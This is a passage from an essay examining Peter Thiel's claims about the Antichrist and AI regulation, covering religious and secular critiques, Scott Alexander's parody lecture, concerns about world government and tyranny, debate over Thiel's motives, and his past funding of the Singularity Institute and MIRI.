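Thiel's belief that the Antichrist can be a system as well as a person is fairly common among Christians, but his view of government is unusual. He has spoken of "how satanic the government is", and cites the story in which Satan tempts Jesus with the kingdoms of the earth. Christian anarchists such as Tolstoy read the Bible similarly, but most churches follow Paul, who wrote in his letter to the Romans that God instituted civil authority.

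The objection that matters most for AI policy concerns the step from cooperation to a world state. The Association of Catholics in Ireland's *Desacralize the katechon do not create empires* disagrees with Carl Schmitt, the German jurist and Nazi Party member who identified a universal world order with the Antichrist and wanted several great blocs to hold it off. Citing Pope Paul VI's 1965 address to the United Nations, it argues that nations should give up some of their sovereignty and cooperate without forming a centralised state. MIRI's proposed halt fits this description because it is a treaty between states, although its inspections and its provision for attacks on illegal facilities make it a borderline case.

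Much of the other religious criticism expressed disapproval but offered little argument. e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (2026) reports that Father Paolo Benanti, who once advised Pope Francis on AI, compared Thiel's plan for the Rome lectures to a "theological regime change". The National Catholic Reporter noted that the Catholic universities first associated with the lectures later denied any official involvement.

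### Alexander's parody

In *The Pope and the Antichrist*, published in First Things in July 2026, Thiel says that the Antichrist interests him mostly because nobody else is talking about it. Farrow, in *Corrupting the Katechon*, calls this odd and untrue. Word on Fire, a Catholic media organisation, lists Nero, Luther, Napoleon, Reagan and Gorbachev among those who have been called the Antichrist.

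Alexander's *My Antichrist Lecture* (2025) began as a talk at a forecasting conference in Berkeley. He published it on Astral Codex Ten that October, complaining that other people were giving whole lecture series on the Antichrist without revealing who it was. The lecture matches each symbol in the Book of Revelation with somebody in the AI business. The Beast makes an image that speaks, so Alexander concludes that it must be a company with a language model. The Beast also has seven heads. He could not find an AI company with seven chief executives or presidents, so he counted co-founders instead. Anthropic had seven, while OpenAI had 11, DeepMind three and xAI five.

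Revelation also says that the heads bear names of blasphemy, and Alexander finds a blasphemous meaning in each founder's name. He reads Tom Brown as "dark twin", since Thomas means "twin" and brown is dark. Alexander then supposes that 1% of people have blasphemous names. On that assumption, the chance that all seven founders would have them by coincidence is 0.01⁷, or one in a hundred trillion.

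Alexander's multiplication is correct, but his inputs are wrong. He made up the 1% and chose his translations after seeing the names. Ben Mann is the "Son of Man" only because Alexander reads the first name in Hebrew and the surname in German. If a reader this flexible could find blasphemy in nine names out of ten, the chance of finding it in all seven founders' names would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%. The multiplication also requires the names to be independent, but Dario and Daniela Amodei are brother and sister, so their surname's resemblance to the demon Asmodeus is counted twice. Even if 10⁻¹⁴ were accurate, it would only be the chance of such a match if Anthropic were innocent. To work out the chance that Anthropic is innocent, one would also need to know how likely it was to be the Beast before considering the names.

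Alexander's Antichrist is on Thiel's side of the argument about regulation. The Dragon gives the Beast its power, as venture capitalists do for companies. Christ's titles include "Son of Man" and "Alpha and Omega". The surname of Marc Andreessen, an investor who campaigns against AI regulation, can be made to mean "son of man", and his firm's short name, a16z, runs from A to Z. Alexander casts Ursula von der Leyen, whose European Commission regulates AI, as the woman clothed with the sun because of a yellow suit. When an audience member objected that Andreessen had no stake in Anthropic, Alexander answered that Andreessen's lobbying might count, or that he might still invest before the end.

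Thiel and his co-author Sam Wolfe do something similar in earnest. "Everybody who thinks about the Antichrist for long enough identifies a specific candidate," they write, and they argue that Pope Benedict XVI privately suspected Hans Küng, a liberal theologian. Their evidence is that Küng resembles the Antichrist in a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov. Solovyov's villain has an honorary doctorate from Tübingen, and Küng taught there. The villain promises universal peace, and Küng wanted peace between nations through peace between religions. But Benedict also taught at Tübingen, from 1966 to 1969, as Thiel and Wolfe mention in their First Things essay, so the Tübingen clue fits him too.

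The parody does not refute the rest of Thiel's argument, which does not depend on names and numbers. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Lonsdale, an investor who has known Thiel for almost 25 years, defends him and treats the Antichrist as an old model that can help people think about new problems. First Things' *When Envy Turns Apocalyptic* describes the pattern in Girard's terms, as a world so frightened of conflict that it gives up freedom and dissent for an illusion of safety. Frightened people do sometimes hand power to those who promise to protect them, and an atheist can worry about that too.

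### The fear of tyranny

Some effective altruists were already concerned about stable totalitarianism, their term for a tyranny that lasts for an extremely long time, perhaps forever. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that the movement had hardly thought about it, which was odd given how often people mention it when introducing the case for protecting the long-term future. Another replied that this overlooked a long-standing focus on China. A third doubted that Thiel was an ally on the subject, and suspected that he calls a government "totalitarian" whenever it is less economically libertarian than he would like, even if it is plainly a liberal democracy.

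The complaint about neglect was fair in 2022. That September, two months before Thiel's talk at Stanford, 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, published *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (Hilton, 2022). Hilton wrote that the organisation knew of nobody working full-time on this risk. The profile also cited the economist Bryan Caplan's worry that a more unified world government would make a lasting tyranny more likely. Effective altruists had therefore already published Thiel's main objection but had done little about it.

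*Risks of stable totalitarianism* (Clare, 2024), also written for 80,000 Hours, considers how a totalitarian group might take over a powerful state or an international governing body, and recommends research on the downsides of global coordination. It also explains how AI could help a tyrant win wars and find dissidents. AI could even solve the problem of succession, because a regime could build its ideology into a system that outlives its leader.

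According to David Althaus, Clare put the chance that a totalitarian regime will control the world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000, partly because most other countries would have strong incentives to resist. Althaus thinks it considerably more likely that such a regime will control a sizeable part of humanity's future. If Clare's figure is right, even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe is 300 times as large. Thiel could fairly object that judging a treaty requires the chance of tyranny in a world that has already built the monitoring to enforce it, which could be far higher than the chance today.

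Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes a secular case close to Thiel's in *In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI* (2025). She borrows the writer Virginia Postrel's contrast between dynamism, in which people learn by decentralised trial and error, and stasis, in which somebody at the top decides what the future should look like. Toner takes the dangers of AI seriously, but worries that many proposals for containing them lean towards stasis and would concentrate power. She wants safety measures that leave room for experiment and competition. Her worry is easier to act on than Thiel's because she can apply it to one proposal at a time.

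Owning AI could lead to tyranny, as banning it could. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, points out that no country today accounts for more than a quarter of world output and no company for as much as 1%, and warns that advanced AI could concentrate power far more. Thiel himself told the Hoover Institution that computers might give China "more powerful Leninist controls", though he thought people exaggerated what AI would change. On another occasion he said that if AI became the only technology that mattered, the future would be uncomfortably centralised. His relative lack of concern about tyrants who own AI therefore depends on his doubts about how powerful it will be, and those doubts are harder to defend in 2026.

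The forum member who reconstructed Thiel's argument guessed that he would tell AI safety researchers to quit or, failing that, to promote growth and minimise the need for government oversight. One commenter strongly disagreed, saying that Thiel accepts the need to mitigate some dangers, as long as doing so does not cause stagnation, and would probably favour differential technology development. Clare similarly recommends defensive technologies that empower individuals. Thiel and much of the movement could probably agree on this approach. Yudkowsky would not think it enough, because he believes that current methods do not give anyone, however good their intentions, sufficient control over how a smart AI turns out.

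## Thiel's motives, and the movement's debt to his money

Many of the people who answered Thiel on the forums focused more on why he said these things than on his premises. Some doubted that he believed what he said. Others thought that his investments had biased him, that he was speaking for political effect, or that he was careless, which is the only one of these criticisms that applies to the argument itself.

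### Whether he means it

One LessWrong reader found the Stanford talk so shallow that he saw at least a 20% chance that Thiel was just saying what he thought would be popular. Another reader there thought that someone who had funded Trump so heavily could hardly be afraid of totalitarianism. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter wondered whether Thiel had any strong ethical views, or whether he liked to sound clever and would mostly choose money and power when it mattered.

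Shallow arguments are weak evidence of insincerity, since sincere people often make them too. Thiel's donations are better evidence, because giving money takes more commitment than making an argument. But he might have backed Trump because he thought Trump would weaken the international institutions that Thiel fears.

Thiel himself has compared Elon Musk's beliefs with his conduct. He told Douthat that Musk had predicted a billion humanoid robots in the United States within ten years. Thiel had replied that growth would then take care of the budget deficit, yet Musk went on worrying about it. Thiel considered it possible that Musk had not thought the prediction through, doubted that the robots would change the economy so much, or was just very unsure. He did not conclude that Musk was lying.

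The same test gives an awkward result for Thiel. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* points out that Thiel warns of the Antichrist while working as a defence contractor who helps the American state watch its own population. Again, this does not prove he is lying. He may think a strong America is the best protection against a world state, or he may not have thought it through.

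A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who follows Thiel closely was sure that he has strong views, and offered a deliberately simplified model of them. In this model, Thiel cares only about himself and wants to live forever. He can't buy immortality, because the research is too expensive even for him and regulation blocks much of it. He can't escape to a floating city or Mars, because existing countries would interfere. He therefore needs his whole society to be free, protect property, pursue progress, and avoid nuclear war and lasting tyranny. Even a completely selfish Thiel would then sincerely hold most of the views he expresses.

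His giving fits the model quite well. Cato Unbound's contributor note *Peter Thiel* lists a prize for research on ageing in mice, an institute for settlements at sea, and the Singularity Institute. The commenter added that almost any very large goal, including reducing existential risk, gives a person reason to collect money and power. Thiel's pursuit of both is therefore weak evidence of what he wants them for.

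The commenter did not think selfishness explained everything. Thiel has become a follower of Henry George, the 19th-century economist who wanted to tax the value of land, and complains that older Americans have robbed the young through high rents, public debt and expensive universities. A cynic can answer that he only wants to stop the young from turning socialist, but the commenter thought that was too indirect a strategy for a purely selfish man.

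Douthat also asked Thiel whether the human race should survive, and Thiel hesitated so long that Douthat remarked on it. He eventually said yes, but added that he wanted a far more radical transformation of the human body and mind than anyone now offers. Someone speaking for political effect would surely have said yes at once. The answer also suggests that he still holds the transhumanist hopes he accuses the Singularity Institute of abandoning.

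### The investor

The suspicion about his investments has a firmer basis. In December 2024 Thiel promoted Crusoe, a company that builds data centres for AI, with the line "The biggest risk with AI is that we don't go big enough." A LessWrong commenter who remembered his donations to MIRI complained that he was now selling a company with the talking points of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. Gizmodo found it predictable that Thiel's Antichrist would be somebody who threatens Thiel's business interests.

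When Thiel has nothing to sell, though, he often says things that would hurt a sale, as when he doubted that AI would end the stagnation. He made an argument to Rogan that most investors in AI would rather not hear. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, highlighted it in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, his commentary on the transcript.

Rogan had made the usual argument for speed, that America cannot slow down because China will not. Thiel replied that the Chinese Communist Party is fanatical about keeping control, and cited its treatment of China's internet companies. He reckoned that these companies were perhaps 80% likely to strengthen the party's grip and 20% likely to loosen it, and that the 20% may have been too much for the party. It pushed aside founders such as Jack Ma of Alibaba and let its own functionaries run the companies. Thiel thought it might hold back AI for the same reason.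 In that case China might not even be competing, and "maybe it could still be stopped".

Pace believed Thiel had been a founding investor in OpenAI and a major investor in DeepMind, and expected him to have a lot at stake in AI companies. He respected Thiel for honestly trying to make the strongest argument he could against a race. He also suspected that Western AI policy specialists were making the case less well in public than Thiel, a venture capitalist, had.

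Thiel was not at all sure of the argument. He said that the party might overestimate its own power and that the AI might go rogue on it. Chinese companies have since stayed within months of the American leaders, so his guess that China might not be a contender looks wrong. But Pace praised him for his candour, and a wrong guess doesn't count against that. The praise is limited, though, because Thiel still opposed global regulation of AI in the same conversation, and an investor in AI would want that conclusion.

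### Politics and carelessness

One LessWrong reader took the Stanford talk as an attack on diversity, wokeness and the universities, and thought Thiel had included AI because professors had begun to worry about it. He thought the charitable explanation was that Thiel was only pretending to think in such partisan terms. Another reader argued that Thiel can be precise when he wants to be, but that when he calls his opponents "the mouth of Sauron", he is telling his companies and political allies what to oppose, and the quality of the reasoning hardly matters.

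A third reader had often heard Thiel make precise arguments in the language of *The Lord of the Rings*. Someone else thought the talk was closer to a speech at a Republican convention than to the lectures Thiel gave about *Zero to One*, his book on startups. That would explain why Thiel exaggerated, but he could still have believed what he was saying.

The charge of carelessness has the most evidence behind it, and it came from one of Thiel's more sympathetic readers, the commenter who defended his sincerity but was often disappointed by his sloppiness. Like the LessWrong readers who found no technical argument in the speeches, the commenter complained that Thiel instead attacks effective altruists for their "vibe" and politics. Rationalists like to discuss AI through forecasts, probabilities of catastrophe and scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data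 used to train it. Thiel seems to know the arguments but dislikes the style and prefers metaphors. When somebody asked whether he had ever engaged seriously with the possibility that AI would transform the world, the commenter could offer little beyond the Douthat interview. Still, the commenter thought some of Thiel's broader complaints about the movement had merit.

Anyone can check Thiel's argument for carelessness by reading it. His sincerity, investments and politics matter when a listener has to take his word for something, such as how the Singularity Institute's people struck him in 2015. They also give a reason to look for evidence he has left out. But nobody needs to trust him to find out what Bostrom wrote, or to consider whether a world state would be hard to undo. When one LessWrong reader warned against interpreting a Trump donor charitably, another replied that readers can work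 out what Thiel could have meant without knowing whether he believes it.

Thiel's side can make the same accusation, because people who work on AI risk earn salaries and reputations that depend on others fearing AI. In 2011 those salaries were modest. The Singularity Institute paid Yudkowsky about $80,000 a year, according to notes by Karnofsky (2011), a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and some of its visiting fellows got only room and board. MIRI's records list Nate Soares as a donor of $33,230. MIRI also weakened its own case for donations by announcing that the research it had raised money for was unlikely to succeed in time. The accusation will carry more weight as the field gets richer. But like the one against Thiel, it is about motives, and a salary that explains why someone looks for dangers doesn't settle whether the dangers are real.

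### What Thiel paid for

Thiel's support for the Singularity Institute began with a matching offer. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the wiki Timelines, he matched donations up to $100,000 between December 2005 and February 2006, and donors gave enough to receive the full match. He joined the Institute's board of advisers that February.

In May 2006 he spoke at the first Singularity Summit, a conference on AI and other future technologies that then ran every year until 2012. *The Optimist*, a book that Gizmodo quotes, describes the Summit as a joint creation of Thiel, the Institute and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The announcement, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, also lists Yudkowsky and Bostrom as speakers. Thiel thus shared a programme with two of the three people he would later call legionnaires of the Antichrist. (The third, Greta Thunberg,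 was three years old.)

Thiel later made larger offers, including backing for a $400,000 matching challenge in 2007. Foresight Institute's *Foresight presents in Thiel Foundation fundraiser* describes an evening called "Breakthrough Philanthropy", where his foundation promised to match each guest's gifts to eight unusual organisations, up to $1,000 per guest for each one. The Singularity Institute was one of the eight, and with about 200 guests it could have received at most about $200,000 from the match.

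The Institute depended on him most around 2010. Its staff told Karnofsky in February 2011 that it had brought in $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel. His contribution was 36% to 50% of its income and equal to about half its annual spending. Thiel also lent the Institute credibility. When Karnofsky objected that few impressive people endorsed its work, the staff named Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as their two biggest supporters.

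In 2013, the year the Institute became MIRI, Thiel spoke at the first Effective Altruism Summit. That winter he matched gifts to MIRI again, and MIRI advertised that he would add three dollars for every dollar from people giving $5,000 for the first time. A year later he pledged $150,000 outright and another $100,000 in matching funds, according to MIRI's *2014 winter matching challenge* (2014). According to Timelines, his support ended in 2015.

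MIRI's *Top Contributors*, updated in April 2026, lists the Thiel Foundation's total as $1,627,000. This confirms the $1.6 million often cited in accounts of the link, though any gifts Thiel made in his own name may be additional. The foundation gave more than four times as much as any other donor on MIRI's list of past contributors. Tallinn, a current donor, has overtaken it by less than $5,000.

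### Whether the Institute changed

Thiel says he funded people who wanted to push AI forward and found around 2015 that they had become Luddites. His donations did stop at about that time, but the Institute was already worried about AI when he first gave it money.

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000 to hasten superhuman AI by building one. Until 2006 its tax filings gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2001 it launched a programming language called Flare to help build that AI, but cancelled it in 2003. By then Yudkowsky had realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. Timelines dates this change of mind to between 2000 and 2003. Thiel made his first offer at the end of 2005.

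The Singularity Institute openly acknowledged the danger in its 2007 appeal. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) reported that the money would support research on "safe, stable self-improving systems". Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007) quoted the Institute as saying it existed to confront "the opportunity and the risk".

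Thiel may have paid more attention to the opportunity. His note at Cato Unbound says that the Institute "promotes the development of artificial intelligence," but the note doesn't mention safety. He had some reason to see the Institute that way. In 2007 it made the AI developer Ben Goertzel its director of research, and in 2008 it gave a grant that helped start OpenCog, his open-source attempt at a general AI. The Institute later lost interest in OpenCog, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010.

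By 2011 the Institute was wary of advancing AI research at all. Karnofsky suggested to its staff that they prove their ability by producing something harmless and useful, such as software for translation or speech recognition. They answered that their mission was to get friendly AI built before unfriendly AI, so publishing general knowledge about how to build AI could work directly against it. They still hoped eventually to assemble a team to build friendly AI, at a cost of several million dollars a year.

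MIRI still officially held that ambition when Thiel stopped giving. From 2013 to 2015 its stated purposes included building, "as necessary", a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane and stable goals. In its appeal for donations, MIRI (2025) says it turned from research to raising the alarm in about 2022.

Thiel is right that the organisation changed greatly, from wanting to build superhuman AI to wanting nobody to build it for a long time. But he dates the change about seven years too early, and he makes the original project sound more carefree than it was when he joined. He may have noticed a gloomier mood among the staff in 2015, and a tax filing would not show that.

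### What the movement says about the debt

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI have published very little about what it meant to take Thiel's money, though MIRI does not hide that it took it. Its *Transparency and Financials* page lists the Thiel Foundation among the donors of $500,000 or more, and *Top Contributors* describes Thiel and other past donors as people "who helped get us to where we are today". Neither page mentions what Thiel has since said about MIRI.

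Pace is more forthcoming. Before he discusses the Rogan interview, he tells readers that Thiel was an early funder of MIRI, spoke at the 2013 summit and for many years funded Leverage Research, another organisation close to the rationalists. He adds that the Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people to leave university and build things, supported several people around LessWrong. He doesn't think Thiel has been active there in the past decade or so.

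Belfield, in *There's no libertarian approach to preventing the end of the world*, plays down the movement's debt to Thiel's money. That seems fair for his own part of the field. Tallinn co-founded the Cambridge centre where Belfield worked, and existential risk research there did not grow out of the Singularity Institute. The same view would be harder to defend for MIRI, since Thiel once covered about half of its costs.

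Outside critics have used the link against both sides. *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025), in the *New Statesman*, cites Thiel's early funding and Musk's and Sam Altman's interest in Yudkowsky, and concludes that "the worst people in the world already admire this guy". Watkins thinks the publicity for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* hides these associations from ordinary readers. But Thiel is a poor example of an admirer, because Watkins himself notes Thiel's remark that regulating AI hastens the Antichrist, and Yudkowsky wants far more than regulation. The old donations show that Thiel once thought the Institute worth supporting, but they are not evidence of whether superintelligence would kill everyone.

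Gizmodo uses the link against Thiel instead, joking that if the Antichrist does prove to be someone like Yudkowsky, Thiel will have only himself to blame. The joke raises a fair question about Thiel's judgement, because he either misjudged the Institute for the ten years or so that he funded it or is misjudging it now.

MIRI no longer needs Thiel's money. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risk, added $1.6 million in matching funds. The total was 57% of the target, but the fundraiser was still MIRI's largest ever. In January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to make up the shortfall, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly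 afterwards. Together these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

Moskovitz's gift alone is about six times the Thiel Foundation's total. His fortune, like part of Thiel's, comes from Facebook, which he co-founded. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which he and his wife fund, had already given MIRI $15.9 million, more than any other donor on MIRI's list. Karnofsky, who in 2011 was "a pretty long way from sold" on the Singularity Institute's team and approach, helped found Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz supplied about 61% of the $16.3 million that MIRI announced from the fundraiser and the two later gifts, a larger share than Thiel provided in the year before Karnofsky's interview.
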